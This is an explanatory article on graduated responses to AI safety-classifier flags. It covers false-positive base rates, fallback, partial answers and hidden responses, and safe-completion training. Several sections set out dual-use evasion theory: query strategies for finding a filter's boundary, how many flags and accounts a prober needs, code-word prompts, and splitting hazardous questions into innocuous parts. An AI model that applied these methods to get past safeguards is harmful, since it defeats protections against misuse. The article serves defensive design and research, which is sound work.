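# Graduated responses to AI safety classifier flags

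## What happens when a safety classifier flags a request

A safety classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, is dangerous. It is separate from the model that writes the answer, although some classifiers read that model's internal activity. Providers such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) run classifiers because training alone does not reliably stop a model from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that bypass a model's safeguards.

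When a classifier flags a request or answer as possibly dangerous, the provider has to decide what to do. The strictest option is a hard block, which gives the user no answer. A graduated response is anything milder, slower or more selective. For example, a weaker model might answer, or the user might wait while a second check runs. One reason to prefer a graduated response is that a flag is weak evidence of danger. Harmful requests are so rare that even a good classifier can raise most of its flags on harmless ones.

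### Where the classifier sits

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common classifier designs. A provider can instruct an ordinary language model to label text as harmful or harmless, or train a model specially for that job. The third design, a linear probe, uses the least compute. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. All three designs can produce a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

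A classifier can read the prompt and act before the model answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Claude cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

Other classifiers work while the model is writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that judges the prompt first and then reads the answer in small batches as it appears, each time together with the prompt. It needs the prompt because some attackers set up a code for the model to use. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the earlier message in which the user made that phrase stand for chemical reagents. This type of classifier can stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard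 the part they have already received.

Still other classifiers run later, over stored conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual exchanges, then analyses each account's summaries to find misuse that shows up only in aggregate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions similar systems for detecting patterns across conversations. A classifier that runs after an answer has been sent cannot block it, so its flags can lead only to later action, usually against the account.

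These responses differ from a refusal by the model itself, which the model writes in ordinary prose as part of its answer. When a classifier stops a Claude model, the developer's software instead receives a machine-readable code giving "refusal" as the reason the answer ended, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

### The flag and the response are separate decisions

In deployed systems, detecting a risky request and refusing it are separate steps. On Claude Opus 5, a flag for risky cybersecurity work sends the request to an older model, while a flag for trying to extract the model's internal reasoning blocks the request outright. If a user has turned off automatic switching, a flag that would have switched models instead pauses the conversation and lets the user choose what to do next.

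The same flag can lead to different outcomes depending on how the request arrived. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that in Anthropic's own apps a weaker model answered flagged prompts. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had set up switching to the weaker model themselves.

Fable 5's classifier also produced a false positive, which is a flag on a harmless request or answer. The day after the model's release in June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI typed in "What is protein?", and the question triggered a downgrade to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that the same question soon got a normal response. The mistake did little harm because a weaker model can explain protein well. If the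 provider had used a hard block instead, the writer would have received no answer. The harm to honest users therefore depends on both how often the classifier wrongly flags them and how the provider responds to a flag.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Both figures sound good. The results, rounded, look like this:

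| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 5,095 requests, and only 95 of them, under 2%, are harmful.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule, and *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden intentions in language models, uses it for the same purpose. Write *t* for the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, *f* for the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, and *p* for the share of all requests that are harmful. Then:

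share of flags that are correct = *t* × *p* / (*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With *t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.0001, the probability that a flagged request is harmful is 0.0186. It is this low almost entirely because *p* is so small. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the same classifier's flags would be right about 66% of the time. People tend to overlook this and read "catches 95%" as "is right 95% of the time". Psychologists call this error the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a paper on predictive monitoring with language models, notes that detectors with strong nominal scores produce many false alarms when the bad event is rare.

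A better classifier helps, but the one in the example would need to improve a lot. It wrongly flags one harmless request in 200. For half of its flags to be correct at the same catch rate, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500.

If the provider answers every flag with a hard block, it turns away 5,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. These false positives do not fall evenly across users. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life sciences work can both set off the classifiers. If security researchers and biologists sent 10,000 of the million requests and attracted half of the false flags, a quarter of their requests would meet a hard block, while most other users would rarely encounter one.

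Nor do the 95 blocks remove 95 dangerous people. Someone who meets a block can reword the request and send it again.

Raising the threshold would flag fewer honest users but miss more harmful requests. For the most severe risks, some providers instead add a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they deliberately flag to miss fewer harmful ones, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. This further lowers the share of flags that are correct and makes the choice of response matter more.

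### The options short of a hard block

A partial answer, also called a safe completion, gives as much help as is safe and leaves out the dangerous detail. A question about a toxin might get an explanation of how the toxin affects the body but not of how to produce it. Developers can prompt such answers by giving the model extra instructions when a classifier flags a request. Anthropic has described doing this when a user may be trying to generate spam or malware.

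A fallback sends the flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one. The user still gets a full answer, but from a model that should be less useful to an attacker. The switch can be automatic, as in Claude's apps, or the user can make it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let ChatGPT users retry a prompt on a less capable model.

A warning tells the user that a request has triggered a safety rule. It can accompany an answer or announce heavier measures. OpenAI sends an error and a warning email to organisations whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels.

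Extra checks hold the answer back while a second, usually more careful system reviews it. If the answer passes, the user has lost only some time. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of a check does not by itself mean they broke a rule. Account limits apply to the person or organisation as a whole. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers that they may temporarily lose some access to a model while the company reviews their activity.

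Human review sends the case to a person. People may be better at the ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and they have to read conversations that may be private. At five minutes a case, the 5,095 flags in the example would take about 425 hours to review.

With delayed enforcement, the provider acts against an account some time after the flagged requests rather than as each one arrives. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5 include a version of this, in which the company cuts off an organisation's access to the model if the organisation's high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

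In a hidden response, the provider changes the answer because of a flag without telling the user. The answer may be vaguer or of lower quality. Extra instructions like those described above also count as a hidden response if the provider doesn't disclose them.

Providers combine these measures. Several providers also offer verified access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Verified access changes which users encounter a safeguard, so it works alongside all the other options.

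### A simple cost model

The options differ in what they cost honest users, in how much harm they let through and in how much they reveal. A rough formula puts the three together:

total cost = (wrongly flagged requests × cost of the response to an honest user) + (correctly flagged requests × harm the response still allows) + what someone probing learns from the response

Probing means sending many requests to learn from the replies where a filter's boundary lies. The formula leaves out harmful requests that the classifier misses, since none of the responses to a flag applies to them. Once the provider moves the threshold, the formula has to count them.

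If a hard block does 1 unit of harm to an honest user, the hard blocks in the example do 5,000 units of harm to honest users and allow none through the flagged requests. Assume, for illustration, that a fallback does a fifth as much harm to an honest user, because the weaker model's answer is usually good enough. The same 5,000 false positives then do 1,000 units of harm. This spares honest users 4,000 units, but the weaker model also answers 95 harmful requests. The trade is a good one if those answers do less than about 42 units of harm each on average, which may well be true for spam. The harm from a biological weapon far exceeds any sensible multiple of one user's annoyance, so the fallback is defensible there only if the weaker model adds practically nothing to what an attacker could do anyway.

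A milder response also lets the provider flag more requests without increasing the total burden on honest users. At a fifth of a unit each, 25,000 false positives add up to the same 5,000 units as the hard blocks did before. The provider can therefore lower the threshold until the classifier wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%. Suppose the classifier now catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. Honest users as a group are no worse off, and the number of misses has fallen from five to one. This is a reason to choose a milder response, apart from kindness to users. OpenAI paired wider blocking on GPT-5.6 with the option to retry on a weaker model because the wider blocking would catch benign users. Anthropic gives a related reason in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A very broad classifier with a fallback let it release the model while it was still refining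 the classifier, rather than hold the model back for weeks or months.

The wider fallback can increase harm if the weaker model's answers are still dangerous. In the same example, five harmful requests got the strong model's full help under hard blocks. Under the wider fallback only one does, but 99 others get the weaker model's help. The change reduces harm only if the weaker model's answer does less than about 4% of the harm of the strong model's answer (four fewer misses, divided by 99 answers). If the weaker model is half as dangerous as the strong one, the provider has made things much worse while appearing to tighten its filter. The classifier's accuracy figures don't measure how much harm the weaker model's answer, or a partial answer, still allows.

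Escalation to a second classifier comes closest to avoiding this problem. In the design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a more accurate one that uses more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first classifier can have more false positives because the system escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them. Suppose the first classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, or about 50,000, and catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones. If the second classifier clears 99% of the harmless requests it sees and confirms 97% of the harmful ones, the system hard-blocks about 500 harmless requests and 96 harmful ones. It therefore blocks fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones than the single classifier does. These figures are optimistic, because the second classifier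 has to judge the harmless requests that look most suspicious, and even with them more than four in five blocks fall on honest users. The provider still needs to decide what a final flag should lead to.

Unlike the other two terms in the formula, the last does not grow with the number of honest users who meet a flag. One patient attacker can account for nearly all of it. An attacker who meets a hard block learns at once that a particular wording was flagged. A clearly labelled fallback reveals the same information and also provides a usable answer. Delayed enforcement and hidden responses reveal less at the moment of the request, but they also withhold that information from honest users, who then cannot reword the question, appeal, or even know that the answer was worse than it should have been.

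## Theory: what a filter's response tells someone probing it

Computer scientists worked out the basic theory of probing by studying spam filters. A spammer can open an account with the mail service they are targeting, send it test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), asked how many test messages a spammer needs to get past the filter. Later work added two complications that matter to AI providers. A flag can lead to a penalty for the sender, and the reply may not clearly show whether the message was flagged.

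### Finding a gap without mapping the filter

The attacker in Lowd and Meek's model starts with two messages, one that the filter flags and one that it lets through. They can submit any message, but learn only whether the filter flagged it. They also have an ideal message and a measure of how much usefulness each change to it loses. A sales pitch, for example, sells less without its key words. The attacker's goal is to find the message that gets through with the smallest loss, or one with nearly as small a loss. They don't need to know how the filter treats every other message. An attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features the filter weighs, such as which words a message contains.

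Lowd and Meek proved that efficient attacks exist against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and flag a message if the total passes a threshold. (Linear probes work this way too, but a user cannot set a model's activations directly.) When the features are numbers, the attacker starts with a flagged message and a harmless one, and changes the flagged message's features one at a time to match the harmless one's until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, so the attacker can use it to build a message at a known distance from the threshold. The attacker then adjusts each of the other features until the verdict flips again. The size of each adjustment gives that feature's relative weight, and the best feature to change is the one with the most weight relative to how much the attacker minds changing it.

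Words are harder to probe because each one is either present or absent. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. But the attacker can manage without one by starting from an altered message that gets through, then undoing the changes one by one, or swapping two changes for a single different one, and keeping every step that still passes. If all changes count equally, the attacker ends up with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes.

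To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. Over half the time, the attack's changes to the message were within 17% of the minimum needed. The attack failed in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's verdict. Sending thousands of queries is practical for someone mailing a test account that nobody watches, but much less so for someone whose flags a provider counts.

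Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to filters that split all possible messages into two regions, one of them convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers are a special case. Suppose the flagged region is convex and the attacker wants to get a message through with the smallest total change, summed over its features. The attacker picks a total and tests only the messages that put all of it into raising or lowering a single feature. If the filter flags all of them, it also flags every message with a smaller total change, because the region is convex, so the attacker tries a larger total. If one gets through, the attacker tries a smaller total. Each round narrows the range that contains the smallest change that works. With 20 features and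 a starting range that spans a factor of 100, finding that change to within 10% takes at most 240 queries.

Mapping the whole boundary of a convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, so a filter can be infeasible to reverse-engineer and still easy to evade. The difficulty of evasion also depends on how the attacker measures changes to the ideal message. If the attacker uses straight-line distance instead of the sum of the changes, the same 20 features and 10% tolerance can require at least seven million queries, by Nelson and colleagues' lower bound.

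Both papers assume a fixed filter that always gives the same verdict on the same message, and an attacker who knows the features and can query any combination of them without limit. Nelson and colleagues list practical obstacles to such an attack: replies may be noisy, the attacker may know only some of the features, and every query has to be a real message, not an arbitrary point in feature space.

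### When flags are what costs

The effect of limiting flags is easiest to see with a filter that has only one dimension. Suppose requests lie along a line of about 1,000 positions, from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, and the filter flags everything past an unknown boundary. If flags have no consequences, an attacker can find the boundary by trying the middle position, discarding the half that the reply rules out, and repeating. Ten replies are enough, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 possibilities. On average, the filter flags about five of the ten requests.

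Now suppose the provider closes the account after one flag. A flag at position 500 would end the search with 499 positions still unchecked, so the attacker has to start at the harmless end and move up one position at a time, for up to about 1,000 queries. If the account stays open until the second flag, the attacker can start with larger steps, trying positions 45, 89, 132 and so on, with each step one position shorter than the last. The first flag shows that the boundary lies within the last step, and the attacker then checks the positions in that step one by one until the second flag. Because the steps shrink, the total never exceeds 45 queries.

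In general, *q* queries with at most *k* flags can tell apart this many possible boundaries:

1 + C(*q*, 1) + C(*q*, 2) + … + C(*q*, *k*)

Here C(*q*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *q* queries draw the flags. For 1,000 possible boundaries the formula gives these worst cases:

| Flags the attacker can afford | Most queries needed | Total cost if a flag costs as much as 100 queries |
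|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1,099 |
| 2 | 45 | 245 |
| 3 | 19 | 319 |
| 4 | 13 | 413 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the strictest limit, one flag. Allowing a second flag cuts the attacker's work by a factor of 22, while raising the limit from three flags to ten saves the attacker only nine queries. But providers can hardly use a lifetime limit of one flag, because it would close most busy accounts. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, like the one in the earlier example, raises about five false flags on an honest customer who sends 1,000 of them.

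The puzzle has a standard form, in which someone must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall and has only a few eggs to break. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, applied it to image filters. Earlier researchers had designed attacks to use as few queries as possible. Debenedetti and his co-authors argue that a service which suspends accounts makes the flagged queries the expensive ones, and they propose a different measure:

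cost = (all queries × cost of a query) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

The last column of the table applies this formula. The two-flag search is best when a flag is as bad for the prober as 100 queries, but a three-flag search is better when a flag is only as bad as ten.

On a standard image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing attacks were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to approach the boundary from the unflagged side, which cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One redesigned attack needed two to three and a half times as many queries as before, but others needed 350 to 1,420 times as many, which the researchers consider probably impractical.

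They also tried the attack designed to draw fewer flags on a commercial detector of sexual images. It drew 79 flags, compared with 172 for the original attack, but used 311 queries in total, compared with 225. The detector did not penalise flags, so the number of accounts each attack would need has to be calculated. Under a rule like Meta's, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations, the new attack would need about 12 accounts and the original about 25. Counting flags makes such an attack harder, but needing 12 accounts is not much of an obstacle to a determined person.

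### When the attacker cannot see the flag

A hidden response makes the attacker guess. Suppose the attacker, judging by the quality of the answer, is right 75% of the time about whether there was a flag. Information theory measures what such a guess is worth in bits. One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the attacker misreads a reply with probability *p*, the reply carries:

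1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.25, H(*p*) is 0.81 and each reply carries about 0.19 bits. Locating one boundary among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so the attacker needs at least about 53 queries instead of ten.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) shows that, for *n* positions, about log₂ *n* / (1 − H(*p*)) queries on average are necessary and sufficient to make the chance of error vanish as *n* grows. It treats the boundary's position as a message that the attacker receives over a noisy channel. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) describes methods that come close to this limit. The searcher keeps a probability for every position and queries near the point that has half the probability on each side. After each reply, the searcher gives more weight to positions on the side the reply points to and less to the rest.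 With 75% accuracy, the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5. A less sophisticated attacker could repeat each of the ten original questions and take the majority answer. To find the right boundary 95% of the time, they would have to ask each question 23 times, or 230 queries in all.

The benefit of hiding a response therefore depends heavily on who is reading it. Someone who recognises a degraded answer 95% of the time needs about 14 queries, hardly more than with a visible block. Someone with 60% accuracy needs about 344, and at 50% no number of queries is enough. Experts are better able than novices to notice that an answer has gone vague or wrong, so a hidden response should delay novices most.

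Hiding flags also undermines the careful search that triggers few of them, because that search depends on noticing the first one. An attacker who misses it keeps sending queries that get flagged. The 53-query search stays close to the boundary throughout and would draw roughly 26 flags instead of five, and the provider would have a record of them all. In theory, therefore, a hidden response protects best when the provider also acts on accounts later. Honest users cannot see the flag either, which is why the practice is controversial.

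The figure of 53 assumes that each misreading is independent of the others. If the same request always produces the same subtly worse answer, an attacker who misjudges it once will probably misjudge it again, so repeating it adds little. Errors may also cluster near the boundary. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies that case, using the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population. The exact dose may be very hard to find because nearby doses have almost the same effect. If the searcher accepts a position that is close enough, the number of queries again grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. An attacker can usually accept that too, so a reply that is unclear only near the boundary hides little that they need.

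### When the reply contains more than a yes or no

AI models return text, which can reveal much more than one bit. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) measured how this affects attacks on seven language models. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, bypass safety training or recover text that the researchers had made the models unlearn. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words needed about 100, and those who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, doubling the estimated information per reply roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only rephrased a fixed request gained far less.

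Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a proof that the attacker needs at least log(1/ε) / *I* queries, where ε is the tolerated chance of failure and *I* is the information per reply. As stated, this cannot be right in every case, because if one reply reveals a yes-or-no secret with certainty, one query is enough however small ε is. The measured relationship between information and queries does not depend on the proof. But the experiments tested the models' own replies and did not compare ways of responding to a classifier's flag.

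A partial answer raises a further problem, because its harmless contents may be useful in themselves. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish an attacker who tries to force out a forbidden answer from one who collects permissible answers and infers the rest. They measure the second attacker's gain as:

leakage = *p*(after) × log( *p*(after) / *p*(before) )

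Here *p* is the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer, before and after the exchange. This number can grow even if no single reply breaks a rule.

In one experiment, a small language model played the attacker and questioned a larger one about hazardous biology and chemistry, while a safety classifier screened both requests and answers. Breaking a question into innocuous parts leaked more information on average than a standard jailbreak method in all four comparisons, though one difference was not statistically significant. This approach typically took about six exchanges per attack and drew between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attack, compared with between 0.13 and 2.07 for the jailbreak method.

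Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that guarantees a cap on such leakage also makes the model less useful to honest users. Their example mechanism randomly withholds responses, including from people with innocent reasons for asking, and does so more often when the possible leak is larger.

### What each response gives away

These results can be applied to a provider's options after a flag. A visible hard block and a visible fallback each reveal one bit.

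A partial answer reveals one bit if it always has the same form. It can reveal more if the provider leaves out more detail as the classifier's score rises. If an attacker can distinguish four levels of detail, each reply can reveal up to two bits, so five replies can reveal up to as much as ten replies of a fixed form. A provider can avoid this by using the same level of detail for everything it flags, but people whose requests were only slightly suspicious would then get less helpful answers.

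Warnings reveal the flag and often something about the account. An attacker who does not know how many flags the provider tolerates has to assume the number is low and search slowly. If a warning reveals that the limit is near, the attacker knows when to slow down or move to another account. Honest customers may need the same information to avoid losing access.

If users can see when an extra check runs, each request has three possible outcomes: no check, a check followed by an answer, or a check followed by a block. The outcome reveals up to 1.6 bits, and it exposes the first classifier's boundary even when the second classifier clears the request. Holding the answer back for human review also reveals one bit, but if each decision takes a day, the ten-step search takes ten days.

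Delayed enforcement gives an attacker time to keep sending requests before the provider closes the account. If the provider answers normally until then, the attacker gets the answers but learns nothing about the flags from them. The closure later shows that some requests were flagged, but not which ones. If the provider blocks flagged requests at once and closes the account a week later, the attacker can use the blocks as feedback and, on the first afternoon, finish a ten-query search for a way past the filter.

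Account limits and required computation reduce how many queries an attacker can make. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes a user's computer solve a puzzle before reading each reply. The puzzles get harder as the account obtains more information. Ordinary users did up to twice as much computation as without the puzzles, and attackers up to 100 times as much. The attackers in that study were trying to copy a model, and the ordinary users sent randomly chosen, typical inputs. A security researcher whose honest requests all fall near a safety filter's boundary might look more like the attackers and get harder puzzles.

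The table applies all this to the line of 1,000 positions.

| Response to a flag | What one reply reveals | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | 1 bit | 10 queries, about 5 of them flagged |
| Visible fallback | The same bit | The same 10 queries, with a weaker model's answer to each flagged one |
| Partial answer | 1 bit, or more if the detail varies with the risk | As few as 5 queries with four levels of detail |
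| Warning | 1 bit, and perhaps how close a limit is | Shows when to slow down or change accounts |
| Visible extra check | Up to 1.6 bits | Exposes the boundaries of two classifiers |
| Human review before answering | 1 bit, after a wait | 10 queries at the reviewers' pace |
| Hidden response | About 0.19 bits at 75% accuracy | At least about 53 queries, roughly half of them flagged |
| Delayed enforcement | Nothing extra until the provider acts | Free probing until then |
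| Charges and account limits | Little by themselves | Up to 45 queries if the attacker can afford two flags, about 1,000 if only one |

### Where the toy case breaks down

Real prompts can vary in many ways, not just along a single line. An attacker can change the wording, the language, the stated purpose or the earlier conversation, and these changes interact. Finding the boundary along one line may also not help the attacker. If answers become dangerous at position 700 and a provider with a safety margin flags everything from 600, an attacker who finds the boundary has only learned which harmless requests get through. To get a dangerous answer, they need a different line, where the filter starts flagging only after the answers become dangerous.

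The theory gives no general figure for how long that takes. In the worst case Lowd and Meek describe, the filter passes only two messages and the attacker knows the less useful one. Finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. Language-model classifiers are unlikely to be that irregular, but nobody has shown that they are linear or convex. Testers therefore have to measure the effort needed against a deployed system.

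New accounts undo much of the benefit of a flag limit. Ten accounts each allowed one flag give an attacker as many flags as one account allowed ten, which brings the search back to ten queries. A limit is therefore only as effective as the provider's ability to link accounts or make new ones hard to get. Attackers can also divide the work and publish what they find, so a jailbreak that took one person 1,000 queries to find takes the next person one. Some attackers practise on a substitute model first. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this preparation draws no flags from the real target, although attacks transferred this way succeed less often.

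Providers can counter an attacker by retraining the classifier during the search, which the basic theory leaves out. Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a later version, and left the question open. The answer presumably depends on how much of the old boundary stays the same after retraining.

Finally, a useful answer gives the prober feedback, whatever the provider discloses. Someone who asks for a program can run it and see whether it works. They can then be almost certain how the filter responded, even if that response is hidden, so the number of queries they need falls from 53 back towards ten. Testing a laboratory procedure, however, may take weeks and expensive materials.

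## Model experiments: partial answers in place of refusals

Partial answers depend on the model more than any other response to a flag does. The model has to work out which details are dangerous and still write something useful without them, whereas a provider can hard-block a request just by stopping the answer. Since 2025, researchers have tested several ways of producing models that can do this, and have roughly measured how much partial answers help the person asking and how much harm they still allow. Finding out how users feel about partial answers requires separate experiments with people.

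### Why judging intent fails

OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models to either answer or refuse a request, depending on the intent the prompt seemed to show. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

One example is a question about the electrical set-up for igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both a fireworks technician and someone building a bomb might need the answer. Two versions of the question ask for the same information, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other opens by asking how to set the material off from far away. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered the engineering version in full, with calculations and recommended components, and refused the other in one sentence. Because the wording decided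 the outcome, a person who was refused could have got the answer by rephrasing the question.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a newer method, gave a partial answer to the engineering version. It declined to supply the specifications but pointed to fire-safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a calculation template without numbers. A licensed technician could use this to find the missing values. Still, the response is closer to a well-explained refusal than to half an answer, and a technician in a hurry might find it little more useful than a plain refusal.

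Refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to the harmful prompts developers use for training. Those prompts also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse in response to both the harmful and the harmless ones. It can then refuse a biologist's question because the question shares vocabulary with one about weapons.

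### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, focuses on whether the answer is safe. OpenAI first had to change its policy. Under the old rule for illicit behaviour, the model refused if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new rule prohibits answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for example by giving step-by-step procedures or help with troubleshooting. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable guide. It should still consider the user's intent when that is explicit. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

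The training has two stages. The supervised stage starts with safety-related prompts, each assigned to a category such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt, the written policy for that category and an instruction to consult the policy before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer in one of three forms:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
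- high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it
- a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil

Another model, also given the policy, filters out the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the new model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

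In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model practises on prompts and OpenAI's reward models score each answer twice. The safety score, *s*, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying goal in another way, such as with a safe alternative. The reward is the product:

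*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for four answers to the same dual-use question show how this works:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The reward pushes the model away from both the dangerous answer and the bare refusal. Because *s* reflects severity, the reward also favors milder violations over worse ones, which a pass-or-fail score would not do. But in this example, the answer that goes slightly too far gets a higher reward than the safe one. The safe answer would get the higher reward only if the other answer's safety score fell below about 0.44. Whether the formula puts safety first therefore depends on how steeply OpenAI's safety scores drop at the edge of the policy.

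### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is closer to what users experienced, but GPT-5 was more capable than o3 and differed from it in many other ways, so the results can't be attributed to safety training alone.

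Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, judged each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The helpfulness averages cover only the safe answers.

| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: effect of safe-completion training | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
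|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 percentage points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | 10 percentage points safer, more helpful |

The largest gain in helpfulness in the controlled pair came on prompts labeled malicious, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model gave more harmful help. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point by replacing "I can't help" with a warning about the danger. Some of the prompts were also probably innocent, because the sorting model tended to label dual-use requests as malicious.

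The gains on benign and dual-use prompts matter more for people whom a filter wrongly flags, but they were small in the controlled pair. Biology was an exception. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that only looked dangerous, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point without changing safety.

The researchers also had a reasoning model, this time without the policy, rate each unsafe answer's harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on the harm's severity and likelihood. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The shift towards milder harm also appeared when the researchers counted all answers, safe and unsafe. Counting only unsafe answers could mislead, because a model that added many trivial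 failures would lower the average severity without preventing any serious ones. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained model to malicious prompts about illicit activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were probably minor.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic graders. The reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written each answer.

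| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. When the reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they also preferred the safe-completion models. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5.

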